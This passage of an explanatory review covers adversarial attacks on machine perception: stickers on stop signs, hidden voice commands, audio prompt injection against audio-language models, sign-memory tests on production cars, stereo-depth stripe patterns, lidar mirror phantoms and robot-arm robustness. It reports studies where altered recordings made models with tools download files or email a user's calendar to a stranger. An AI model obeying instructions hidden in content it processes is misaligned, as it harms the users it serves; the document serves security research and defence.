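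Gilmer and colleagues added that cars have to cope with such situations anyway. Signs blow over in the wind, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and people wear T-shirts with road signs on them. Detectors also miss some ordinary signs. A car that can safely handle a missing stop sign should also handle one that its detector misses because of stickers. This argument doesn't fully cover misreading, because a car that reads a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" gets a wrong instruction rather than none.

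The objection is persuasive as a prediction of what vandals will do. It also fits the phishing case that NIST described, in which real attackers used crude tampering.

One reply is that a stickered sign is less conspicuous than a missing one. Drivers notice a missing stop sign and may report it, but they can still read a stickered one and stop as usual, so it might stay up for weeks with only machines misreading it. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtler attack may last longer and be easier to deny. This is an advantage for a patient attacker, but the experiments give it limited support. Eykholt's team designed their stickers to pass for graffiti but didn't measure whether passers-by would be suspicious. Chen and colleagues, whose signs hid best from a detector, thought people would probably notice them.

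Another reply is that these attacks scale, because an expert needs to calculate a pattern only once and anyone with a printer can then copy it. But somebody still has to visit each sign, just as they would to cover it with a bag, and the bag works on every make of car. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) avoided these visits by putting a nearly transparent sticker on the camera lens, so that one sticker affected every object of a chosen kind. It produced the intended wrong label about half the time, for example "computer mouse" for a keyboard. But the attacker then needs access to each car's camera, and could simply cover the lens instead. Scale is a weak argument for road signs, but it would be a stronger one for sound, because a single television advertisement can reach many voice assistants at once.

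The best reason to take the sticker experiments seriously applies even without an attacker. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) argue in *Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples matter partly because they suggest that networks are not robust. Putting a bag over a stop sign can't test this, because it leaves no visible sign to recognise, and a person who didn't know the junction would miss it too. The stickers left a red octagon with the word "STOP" on it, and the classifiers still got it wrong. They had evidently not learned to rely on those features as people do, which is the safety concern about such networks.

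How much this matters for safety depends on how often something similar happens by accident. Gilmer and colleagues would rather test networks on naturally occurring changes, and they cite an experiment in which moving one object around a scene sometimes made a detector miss other objects. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of the paper. He argued that for security, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many networks. Both positions are reasonable, because Goodfellow was writing about deliberate attacks, while a car maker also has to worry about ordinary damage.

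Chen and colleagues tested their detector on four photographs of unusual real stop signs, including signs with graffiti, stickers or weather damage. It recognised all four, three with 99% confidence and one with 64%. Four hand-picked photographs can't establish an error rate, but they suggest that ordinary graffiti interferes with a detector much less than a pattern designed to fool it.

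## Experiments on speech recognisers that hear hidden commands

A speech recogniser is a program, now usually a neural network, that turns recorded sound into text. Phones and smart speakers have used speech recognisers to take spoken commands for years, and some robots now do too. Researchers began hiding commands from human listeners shortly before the sticker attack on stop signs. They faced a similar difficulty, because a change that works in a computer file may not work after the sound is played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone across a room.

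### Noise that phones obeyed

For *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) distorted spoken commands until people struggled to understand them but phones still recognised them. They treated Google's recogniser as a black box and worked by trial and error. They played the results through loudspeakers about three metres from an Android phone and an iPhone, with background noise recorded in places such as a shopping mall. The phones recognised the distorted "OK Google" in 38 of 40 trials, while paid listeners understood it only 22% of the time. "Turn on airplane mode" worked in 18 of 40 trials. "Call 911" failed as a hidden command because listeners understood it 94% of the time.

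The phones didn't respond from more than 3.5 metres away. Journalists who played YouTube recordings of the commands from their laptops also had limited success, according to Nextgov's *The Demon Voice That Can Control Your Smartphone* (2017). Their phone recognised "What is my current location" as anything from "rate my current location" to "Frank Ocean".

The team also attacked CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, with full knowledge of how it works. The commands in this attack sounded like white noise. Sphinx recognised one of them in 82 of 100 plays from half a metre, while listeners who tried to write such commands down captured the meaning in only one of 377 attempts. But Sphinx relied on older statistical methods, so the result is only weak evidence about deep neural networks.

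Carlini later told Communications of the ACM that the noise could make a device open web pages. For phones, the paper gives counts for only the three commands above. It lists "okay google, browse to evil.com" among the commands made for Sphinx, which outputs text and has no browser.

### From similar phrases to any phrase

In 2017, researchers at Facebook and Bar-Ilan University hid messages in ordinary speech with a method called Houdini. Its serious limitation was that the hidden phrase had to sound like the spoken one. Carlini and Wagner (2018) removed that limitation with a white-box attack on Mozilla's open-source recogniser DeepSpeech, described in *Audio Adversarial Examples*.

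DeepSpeech cuts a recording into 50 slices per second and calculates the probability of each letter for each slice. It then outputs the text that best fits those probabilities. An attacker who knows the network's weights can calculate how a small change to each sample of the recording would affect the probability of a chosen phrase. The attacker keeps adjusting the samples until DeepSpeech outputs exactly that phrase, then looks for quieter changes that still work.

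Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings, chose ten wrong phrases for each, and made the recogniser transcribe the chosen phrase every time. They measured the loudness of the added sound by comparing its highest peak with that of the original recording. On average, the added sound was 31 decibels quieter, which means that its peak was about one thirty-fifth as high. They compared this to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking.

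The examples varied widely around this average, though, with 95% falling between −15 and −45 decibels. At −15 decibels, the peak of the added noise is more than a sixth as high as that of the original audio. Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger (2022) reran the attack for *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* and wrote that a listener could hear the noise in many cases.

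The linear shortcut that Goodfellow and colleagues used to fool image classifiers could make DeepSpeech mishear a phrase but couldn't make it transcribe a chosen one. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the linear explanation doesn't hold for audio.

The attack worked only on audio files. The altered recordings lost their effect when someone played them through a loudspeaker and recorded them again, and even faint random noise could make them fail. Carlini and Wagner made some examples that withstood such noise, but the added sound had to be about 10 decibels louder. They acknowledged that the real-world threat was limited.

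Markert's team tried to insert a single negation into the transcript in 40 English and 40 German test cases, and succeeded every time. An error this small would reverse the meaning of an order to a machine.

An attacker can cause some errors without knowing anything about the network. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Tay, Ng and colleagues (2021) overlaid each recording with a reversed copy of itself, 15 decibels quieter. DeepSpeech's word error rate rose from 13% to 35%, while that of seven human listeners rose only from 7% to 10%. The listeners could replay the clips, unlike someone who hears an order only once. An attacker can't use this method to choose what the machine hears, but the results suggest that overlapping sounds confuse recognisers far more than they confuse people.

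### Commands in songs

In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) tried to make hidden commands work when played through the air. They hid 12 commands in 26 songs, using full knowledge of the open-source recogniser Kaldi. Kaldi recognised every command when given the files directly, and the added sound had at most about 4% of the song's power.

Commands that could still be recognised after being played through a loudspeaker needed much more added sound, with roughly 70% of the song's power. The team played two commands from three loudspeakers, 1.5 metres from an iPhone, and passed the phone's recordings to Kaldi. Kaldi recognised between 60% and 96% of the words, depending on the loudspeaker. These figures are for individual words, so the share of complete commands recognised may have been lower.

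About 65% of listeners said that the more strongly altered songs sounded abnormal, and many blamed the loudspeaker. No listener identified any word of the hidden commands.

The iPhone in this test served only as a microphone, because the team knew of no commercial device that ran on Kaldi. Two of three hidden commands also worked reliably on products from the Chinese company iFLYTEK, whose recogniser the team could not inspect. In a simulated radio broadcast, "open the door" appeared as text on several phones. None of the songs fooled DeepSpeech until the team altered them again for it.

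Other researchers have sent commands by ultrasound, which people can't hear. That attack exploits a flaw in microphones rather than in the neural network, and a better microphone can stop it.

### Attacks on present audio-language models

Many newer assistants run on an audio-language model instead of a separate recogniser. This is a large language model that takes in sound directly and can both discuss a recording and follow a spoken request.

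For *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) attacked the audio-based language model Qwen2-Audio with full knowledge of its weights. When they supplied short noises as files, the model wrote out phrases such as "Hey Qwen, send money to X" every time. They then played a noise from a laptop, recorded it on an iPhone and gave the model the recording. A noise calculated without allowing for playback never worked, but one calculated to withstand it succeeded in all ten runs. Instructing the model to ignore background noise didn't protect it. However, Qwen2-Audio wasn't connected to a bank account or calendar, and the test didn't include wake-word detection or password checks.

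Carlini and Wagner asked whether a single added sound could make a speech recogniser transcribe any recording as a chosen phrase. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) report something close to this in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*. Their reusable perturbation steered Qwen2-Audio's output across different recordings and speakers, and they needed access only to the part of the model that processes sound.

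Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. They altered recordings that a user might unknowingly give to an assistant, for example to transcribe. They disguised the alteration as a slight echo and designed it to work whatever the user asked. Across 13 models with published weights, average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% for different kinds of misbehaviour. One older model, SpeechGPT, resisted much better, probably because it reduces all sound to only 1,000 possible units, which limits the fine changes an attacker can make.

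Three of the models could use software tools, and the altered recordings made them search the web, download a file, or read a calendar and email its contents to a stranger. The team also tried commercial services from Microsoft and Mistral. Recordings created using published versions of the same models triggered unwanted tool use in 58% and 65% of attempts. The rate was 41% for a larger Mistral model that shares only its sound-processing part with the model used to create the recordings. The team had picked recordings that already worked on its own copies, so recordings not selected this way would succeed less often.

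These attacks still work in 2026, provided the attacker has the weights of the target model or a closely related one. This condition is realistic, because many companies publish their models' weights. Chen and colleagues found that attacks transferred poorly between unrelated models, and they did not test phones, smart speakers or other complete devices.

Much simpler methods can also mislead a model. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report that they misled Google's Gemini 3 Pro about sounds in 80% of attempts by asking loaded questions or inserting speech that described events that never happened. A machine that listens for alarms or cries for help could make this kind of error, though the study tested answers to questions, not actions.

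### Robots that take spoken orders

In a demonstration in China, the security group Darknavy took over a commercial humanoid robot using only spoken commands, according to Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*. The hijacked robot then passed the attack by short-range wireless to another robot, which was not connected to the network. In Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, a reporter describes a Darknavy expert taking control of a humanoid made by Unitree. The robot stopped responding to its controller and, on the expert's command, rushed at the reporter swinging its fist.

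Slashdot attributes the takeover to weaknesses in the robots' AI-driven control systems, which is a different fault from mishearing. Even when a recogniser transcribes an order perfectly, the robot is unsafe if its software carries out an order it should reject. Some takeovers involve no speech. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a Bluetooth flaw through which one infected robot could automatically infect others nearby.

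None of the hidden-command experiments used a robot or a vehicle. They show that the speech recogniser in such a machine could fail, and Darknavy's demonstration shows that an unauthorised order can lead to violent movement. None of these studies made a robot move with a sound that people would take for noise or music.

### Testing the malware claim

A speech recogniser turns sound into text, not software, so Edwards's claim that smart speakers "could turn seemingly benign phrases into malware" is literally wrong. A more charitable reading is that the recogniser could transcribe a harmless-sounding phrase as a command, and that the device could then pick up harmful software by carrying out that command.

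Many experiments have produced the wrong transcription, but fewer have shown a device acting on it. The phones in the 2016 study responded to hidden commands, and the models in Chen's study operated their tools. The DeepSpeech and Kaldi experiments produced only text. When Carlini hid "OK Google, browse to evil.com" in a clip of Verdi's *Requiem*, he fooled a transcription program. The Next Web (2018) reported that nobody had yet seen such an attack outside research.

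None of these studies delivered harmful software through a misheard phrase. Carlini and colleagues only mentioned that an attacker might next open a web page carrying malware. Chen's team came closest, with recordings that made three models download a file from an address of the attacker's choosing in 78% to 100% of trials. The address was a harmless placeholder, and a real file would still have had to get past the device's protections to run. Edwards's claim therefore went well beyond the evidence available in 2019. By 2026, only the last event had not been demonstrated.

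### Why a misheard command is also a false permission

When a car misreads a stop sign, other sources such as a map or lidar may correct the error. A spoken command, however, both instructs a device and authorises it to act. Tay and colleagues describe the recogniser's text as authenticating the assistant to carry out an action. If that text is "open the front door", a map or lidar cannot show whether the owner wanted the door open.

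Audio-language models make this problem worse because they receive instructions and ordinary recordings through the same channel. In Chen's scenario, the user asks for a transcript, but the model follows instructions in the recording instead.

Failing to hear an order can be dangerous too. Carlini and Wagner found that making DeepSpeech transcribe speech as silence was easier than making it transcribe a particular phrase, and the added sound could be more than 45 decibels quieter than the speech. A robot whose recogniser had the same weakness could miss a shouted "stop", so robots need a way to be stopped that doesn't depend on speech.

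### What safeguards can do

A device usually has more time to check a spoken command than a car travelling at 50 km/h has to check a stop sign. The simplest check is for the device to beep or flash when it accepts a command. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker would have great difficulty cancelling out a beep, but they expected people to get used to it and ignore it. A signal also helps only if someone is present and can undo the action.

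Asking for confirmation before acting is safer, but a fixed spoken "yes" adds little because an attacker can hide that too. Carlini and colleagues considered audio puzzles meant to be solvable only by people, but found that Google's recogniser perfectly transcribed more than two-thirds of those from Google's own service. Confirming with a button avoids the problem but defeats part of the purpose of a voice interface.

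One model in Chen's study, Voxtral-Mini, often prompted the user for confirmation before sending an email. The attack on the calendar succeeded against it 59% of the time, compared with 83% and 95% for the other two models. Confirmation is much more effective when the surrounding software always requires it than when it is left to the model, which sometimes skips it.

Speaker checks, which compare a voice with the owner's, can reject a stranger or a noise that doesn't sound like anyone. They are weaker against someone who has recordings of the owner. Carlini and colleagues cite a system that imitated George W. Bush's voice from ten minutes of his speech, and *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) describes direct attacks on such checks. Owners may also turn the check off if it keeps rejecting them. The check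 can't help when the owner supplies the altered recording, as in Chen's scenario.

Software can also inspect or clean the sound, but these defences tend to weaken once attackers know about them. Slightly changing the playback speed of the recorded noise, or compressing it, stopped Sadasivan's attack completely, but the team warned that an attacker could allow for both when calculating the noise. Chen's best detector, which examined the model's attention, caught 93% of altered recordings. That fell to 69% when the team redesigned the attack to avoid detection, and the redesigned attack succeeded almost as often as the original.

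Limiting what voice commands can do works even when every other check fails. A device that never unlocks a door by voice won't do so because of a misheard song, and an assistant without a download tool can't fetch a file. The limit has to be enforced outside the speech-recognition network, or the same false command could lift it. It also has to account for commands that are dangerous only in some situations, such as "move forward" when someone is standing in front of the robot. Even then, it applies only to commands that pass through it. After taking control remotely, Darknavy's experts bypassed the robot's official controller and operated the motors directly.

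## Tests on complete vehicles

Eykholt's team left open whether stickers that fool a detector could also fool a complete vehicle. Car makers keep their networks secret, so the direct way to find out is to drive a production car towards an altered sign and see how it responds. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) did this with four car models from best-selling US brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. Only two earlier academic studies of printed sign attacks had tested a commercial system, each using a single car model.

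### Thirty combinations on four cars

The four cars, from model years 2023 and 2024, all show the driver the road signs they recognise. Wang and colleagues labelled them C1 to C4 without revealing which was which. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed limit signs, which makes five pairs of car and sign.

The team tried three published hiding attacks on each pair: the stickers that Eykholt's team had designed for detectors, those of Zhao and colleagues, and a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2022. None of these groups had released its code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks from the papers with advice from the original researchers. Wang's team calculated each pattern twice, once for YOLO and once for Faster R-CNN, and relied on the patterns transferring to the unknown network in the car. With five pairs, this made 30 combinations.

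For each combination, they drove the car past the sign three times at 5 mph (8 km/h), starting about 50 metres away, on the empty roof of a car park. An attack counted as successful if the car did not display the stop sign before passing it, or the speed limit on passing it. The cars displayed every unaltered sign. The table shows how many of the six patterns hid each sign. The three runs for each combination always gave the same result.

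| Car | Stop sign | 25 mph sign | Sign memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0 of 6 | Not supported | No |
| C2 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | Not supported | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Not supported | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect, and the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research networks. Their reported rates also poorly predicted which attack would work on a car. Jia's method never worked, despite having the highest reported transfer rate (89.8%), while one version of Eykholt's stickers, which had the lowest (18.9%), hid the stop sign from C2 every time.

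The 6.67% success rate applies to an attacker who picks one pattern without testing it first. An attacker who rented the same car model and tried all six patterns beforehand would have found a working pattern for one of the five pairs of car and sign.

### Sign memory

Wang and colleagues investigated why the attacks did so badly. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed that place, and did so in every trial, even after 60 seconds. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps an object for three seconds at most.

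When a car stores each sign it detects, hiding a real sign becomes harder and faking one becomes easier. Suppose a car has *n* independent chances to detect a stop sign as it approaches, and stickers make it miss the sign with probability *p* each time. The car stores the sign after one detection, so the stickers must work every time, which happens with probability *p*^*n*. A fake sign that fools the car with probability *p* at each chance has to succeed only once, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 10, the real sign stays hidden about 0.1% of the time, while the fake sign is stored about 99.9% of the time. An experiment that measured only the share of video frames in which each attack worked would score both at 50%.

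This calculation assumes that the chances are independent, but successive frames show the same sticker in nearly the same light. Such correlation narrows the gap between the two attacks but doesn't reverse it. If all ten chances succeeded or failed together, both probabilities would be 50%. In an intermediate case, an attack might work 90% of the time in half of all lighting conditions and 10% of the time in the other half. The average would still be 50%, but the real sign would stay hidden about 17% of the time and the false one would register about 83% of the time.

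Wang's team repeated the older attacks on research detectors and used these formulas to estimate their success at 25 to 35 mph. When Zhao's attacks were designed with full knowledge of the detector, the hiding stickers worked in 87.1% of frames, about three times the share for the false stop sign. With memory included, the estimates were 45.1% for hiding the sign and 87.6% for the false one. On research detectors they were not designed for, the three hiding attacks worked in 39.1% of frames on average, which fell to 12.6% with memory. Much of the gap between 51.6% and 6.67% may therefore come from measuring the first figure per frame and the second per drive.

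Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because no pattern fooled C1, which had no memory. The only car that any pattern fooled was C2, which had memory. The cars' networks may differ from the research networks in ways that nobody outside the companies can check.

The formula for hiding also counts an attack as a failure if the car detects the sign only at the last moment. When Wang's team tested Eykholt's stickers on the detector they were meant for, the stickers worked in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, in 65.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, and in only 10% between 5 and 10 metres. If the detector has one independent chance to detect the sign in each five-metre stretch, the sign stays hidden until the car is 15 metres away about 65% of the time, but all the way to the car only about 0.65% of the time. Zhao's braking distance, scaled to 50 km/h, is about 14 metres, so a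 car travelling at that speed could not stop in time if it first detected the sign at 10 metres.

### What slow drives and dashboards leave open

The low speed probably made the hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than four seconds at 50 km/h. Suppose the car checks for the sign once a second, and stickers make each check fail 90% of the time, independently of the others. The car would then miss the sign in all 22 checks about 10% of the time, but in all four checks at the higher speed about 66% of the time. Motion blur at higher speed could make the attacks either more or less effective.

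Three runs are also a very small sample. An attack that works half the time would fail three times in a row one time in eight. At the usual 95% confidence level, three failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%. The team explained that three runs for every sign already took more than two hours per car, and that the light would change during a much longer test.

The researchers estimated that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes every car sold by five brands, although the researchers tested one model from each of four brands.

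The experiment supports only the claim that two patterns stopped one driver-assistance system from displaying a stop sign. The team judged success by the display, so the results don't show whether any of the cars would have driven differently. UC Irvine (2025), where most of the team worked, nevertheless announced that such stickers "can confuse self-driving vehicles" and listed unintended emergency braking and speeding among the possible effects.

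### False signs on production cars

Wang told the university that sign memory made faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected", but the team's tests on production cars covered only hiding attacks. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports later tests of appearing attacks on two production cars. The researchers used an image generator to make patterns that look like graffiti or advertising but that a detector identifies as a road sign. They drove each car past the patterns ten times per scenario, with the pattern either straight ahead or to the side, and moved the car away between runs to clear its sign memory.

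The cars displayed the false sign, either a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" warning, in 97% of the drives. The difference from 6.67% is consistent with the expected effect of sign memory, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the cars, signs and attack methods differed. The patterns were also more noticeable than the researchers wanted. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took them for the real sign, and only 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life.

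On real cars, the result was again an image on a screen. Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving only in simulation, where a false stop sign made an automated car stop in all ten runs. Patterns from earlier studies never made the car stop, because the software recognised them too late for them to affect its plan.

Wang's team did not test attacks that make a car mistake one sign for another. They pointed out that the effect of memory in such attacks would depend on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. If it doesn't, the car could keep a wrong label from a distance even after reading the sign correctly close up.

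### Earlier tests that moved the car

Some older experiments did change how a production car drove. The best-known misreading comes from *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), by the security company McAfee. McAfee's researchers put a strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign, and the Mobileye cameras in two 2016 Teslas read the sign as 85 mph, according to TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*. The cruise control then began accelerating towards that speed.

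This test showed every step from a misread sign to a dangerous movement, but one step depended on the driver. According to The Register (2020), the driver had to switch on the cruise control after the camera had misread the sign. A driver would probably have noticed the acceleration, and in the test the driver slowed the car safely. Fortune (2020) reported that Mobileye's latest camera did not show the same weakness. Mobileye objected that a person could have misread the sign too, in which case the error was dangerous but not absurd.

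A year earlier, Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reported that small stickers on the road surface led Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, to steer into the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that the researchers had altered the car's surroundings and, according to The Drive, noted that the driver has to step in when Autopilot makes a mistake.

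Other researchers projected or displayed images for only a fraction of a second. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) summarises tests in which 0.42 seconds was enough to affect a Tesla and 0.125 seconds was enough to affect a Mobileye device. *bAdvertisement* (2022) recounts one of these tests, in which the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road when a digital advertisement showed a stop sign so briefly that a person might not have noticed it.

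The Mobileye 630 PRO, used in several of these studies, is an add-on camera with a small screen. It only warns the driver, as *MobilBye* (2019) explains, so a false sign can't make the car brake. As *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* noted when it reported an attack by drone, experiments on the device still have an advantage over those on classifiers that researchers trained themselves, because drivers really used the product. *bAdvertisement* found that the device ignored a sign's colour and surroundings, which helps to explain why a sign in a printed advertisement could fool it.

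Production cars also make such errors when nobody is attacking them. *bAdvertisement* shows a Tesla mistaking a Burger King sign for a stop sign and the moon for a yellow traffic light. These mistakes are closer to the absurd errors in the safety argument than the misreading of McAfee's altered 3 is, but two pictures can't show how often they happen or whether the cars braked.

Flashing emergency lights are another ordinary sight that may cause recognition errors. For *PaniCar* (2025), Feldman, Shams and colleagues filmed a car with emergency lights through the front camera of a 2023 Tesla. One research detector's confidence that the footage showed a car fell from 98% with the lights off to as low as 3% with them on. The team had no access to Tesla's own detector, so the experiment tested the car's camera but not its driving software. NHTSA told the researchers it was aware of some driver-assistance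 systems that "have not responded appropriately" to emergency lights in certain circumstances.

### Stripes that shift apparent distance

A vehicle can also recognise an object correctly but misjudge its distance. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used simple repeating patterns such as stripes to cause this error in stereo cameras, which estimate distance from two lenses placed side by side.

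Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted sideways. Nearer points shift more. If the lenses are *B* metres apart, the focal length is *f* pixels and the shift is *d* pixels, the distance is *f* × *B* ÷ *d*. Suppose *f* is 700 pixels and *B* is 0.12 metres. If the back of a car shifts by 7 pixels, it is 12 metres away. Suppose someone then covers the back of the car with identical stripes that repeat every 3 pixels in the image. The software may match a stripe in one image with the stripe next to the correct one in the other, and measure a shift of 10 or 4 pixels. The car then seems to be 8.4 or 21 metres away.

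University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The automated vehicle's software judged part of the vehicle ahead to be closer than it was, and half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. The researchers also made the ZED2, a popular commercial stereo camera, register obstacles as up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than they were.

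This is stronger evidence of physical danger than a misread sign shown on a dashboard, because the error affected the brakes. But the test used a research vehicle at a controlled site, and the demonstration at speeds up to 40 km/h took place in the driving simulator CARLA. The braking test made the obstacle seem closer, but making it seem farther away could be worse, because the vehicle might brake too late.

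In *Will it stop?*, Cellina, Donà and colleagues (2026) drove two production cars towards a stationary car on a proving ground, without attacking the cars' systems. The emergency braking systems mostly reacted only when a collision was near, while the adaptive cruise control slowed the cars more gradually and in a wider range of conditions. A false obstacle might therefore have to seem very close to trigger the emergency brakes, but could affect cruise control sooner. Cellina and colleagues warned that researchers still know too little about how such systems behave outside standard tests.

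Bhupathiraju and colleagues attacked three neural networks and two conventional matching algorithms, which compare small areas of the two images by fixed rules. The conventional algorithms had the weakness too, so replacing the network with older software would not remove it. Results for networks may depend on the pattern, since Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *DepthVanish* that a plainly repeated pattern barely changed one network's estimate.

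Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, said that the error "can also happen naturally", without an attacker, for example with the stripes of a fence. Damage to the camera can have a similar effect. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers put a scratched glass cover over one lens of a commercial stereo camera and a clean cover over the other. The scratches changed the camera's distance estimate even though the view through the other lens was clear.

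Rampazzi's team proposed software that detects when a repeating pattern makes several matches look equally good and then suppresses the doubtful distance estimates. Because it targets the ambiguity, it should help with fences as well as attacks. In Duke University's *WARNING*, the researcher Pajic had recommended stereo cameras as a check on fooled lidar, but stripes can cause errors in stereo cameras too.

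### Driverless systems in simulation

No published study seems to have tested these attacks on a commercial driverless taxi. Cost and safety may be part of the reason. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) reports a survey in which 62.3% of academic researchers used simulation, while 52.7% of industry practitioners focused on real-world tests. This suggests that the people with the most access to complete vehicles work for the companies that build them.

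Academic researchers have attacked complete driving programs. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to make lidar report a vehicle that wasn't there. A mirror redirects the laser pulses, but lidar calculates positions as if they had travelled in a straight line, so it places the reflected object in the wrong spot. In every successful attack, the driving program stopped the car for the phantom vehicle, sometimes so abruptly that a following vehicle would probably have hit the car.

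*MirrorGuard* (2026) added a car driving behind the self-driving vehicle. In the CARLA simulator, the open-source driving program Autoware stopped for a phantom obstacle in every run with a mirror and in no other run. The stops were short, with a median of 0.88 seconds in one of the two mirror positions, but the car behind hit the stopped vehicle every time. A simulated follower can't establish how often this would happen on a real road, because that depends on how closely people follow and how quickly they react. A filter that removed more than 98% of the phantom laser points prevented both the stops and the collisions.

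In these runs, a neural network labelled the phantom as a car. It had identified the shape correctly, because the points came from a reflection of a vehicle, but the lidar had put them in the wrong place. As the simulated vehicle drew nearer, the visible part of the phantom shrank until the network's confidence fell below its threshold of 0.35. Autoware then dropped the phantom and drove on, although the lidar was still reporting more than a hundred phantom points per scan.

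## Experiments on robots controlled by neural networks

When a robot runs on a vision-language-action model, a recognition error leads directly to a wrong movement, such as an arm reaching for the wrong place. The robot has no list of objects like a car's, from which a planner could still reject a misread road sign. Researchers have tested such models on simulated and real arms, both with ordinary changes to the scene and with printed patterns designed to make the arm fail.

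### Errors that grow and errors that fade

In most of the sign experiments, a network's output for one picture did not affect the next picture. In a robot, the network picks a small movement, the arm makes it, and the camera records the changed scene. A simulated task can take up to 520 of these steps, so a small error can grow over time, but the network also has many chances to correct it.

Suppose the arm's hand is *e* millimetres off the right path. At each step, the network's reaction to the new picture multiplies the old error by *g*, and the network adds a fresh error of *b* millimetres, so the next error is *g* × *e* + *b*. If *b* is 2 millimetres and *g* is 0.8, the network removes a fifth of the old error at every step, and the error levels off at 2 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 10 millimetres. If *g* is 1, the network corrects nothing, and the hand is 10 centimetres off after 50 steps. If *g*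 is 1.05, the hand is 42 centimetres off after the same number of steps.

The factor can rise above 1 because these networks learn mainly from demonstrations in which the hand stays close to the right path. Once the hand has strayed, the robot's own error has caused a distribution shift: the camera shows scenes unlike the training examples, and the next movement may be worse.

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated attacks on a robot arm. With an older type of printed patch in view, the arm strayed briefly and typically recovered. The paper's own patch usually turned the arm's first movement 30 to 60 degrees away from the normal direction. The arm briefly began to recover, then swerved again. Short tasks with little room to move were harder to disrupt, because the arm could correct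 small deviations before the end.

### Ordinary changes to the scene

LIBERO is a widely used simulated test in which an arm carries out 40 household tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Many systems now succeed in more than 90% of attempts. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked how much of that success depends on the scene staying the same. With no attacker involved, they created 10,030 variations by changing one of seven things: the layout of the objects, the camera, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background or the amount of image noise. Some variations moved the camera up to twice as far away, and others turned it by 2 to 10 degrees. In most cases, a person looking through the moved camera would still see where the soup was.

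OpenVLA, an open model with about seven billion weights, succeeded in 76.5% of the standard tasks but only 15.6% of the varied ones. When the camera moved, it succeeded in 0.8% of tasks.

Newer systems do much better. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the model ABot-M0 on the standard tasks and tested it on the varied ones without further training. *ΔWAM* (2026) lists results for several other recent systems, including π0.5. The table gives success rates for this version of ABot-M0, π0.5 and three systems that Fei's team tested.

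| System | Standard tasks | All varied tasks | Camera moved | Starting pose changed | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 15.6% | 0.8% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 53.6% | 13.8% | 6.0% | 85.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.6% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 88.7% |
| ABot-M0 | 96.75% | 80.03% | 65.67% | 60.77% | 94.92% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 85.7% | 75.4% | 77.5% | 96.9% |

ABot-M0 failed about one standard task in 31 and one varied task in five. Its failure rate rose sixfold, but its performance did not collapse as OpenVLA's did. Small differences in the table mean little, because scores depend on training as well as the model. For example, a rerun of π0 listed in *ΔWAM* scored 69.4% on the varied tasks instead of 53.6%. *ΔWAM* also introduces a system with a stated total of 87.8%, which would be the highest, but the system's seven category scores don't support that figure. They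 average about 82.8% when weighted by the number of tasks in each category.

These percentages also don't measure how often a robot would fail in a kitchen. Fei's team chose the changes to expose weaknesses, and a camera bolted to a wall may not move for years. But a real kitchen can change in several ways at once, and when the team combined two changes, the success rate fell further than expected from their separate effects.

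### What the networks had learned instead

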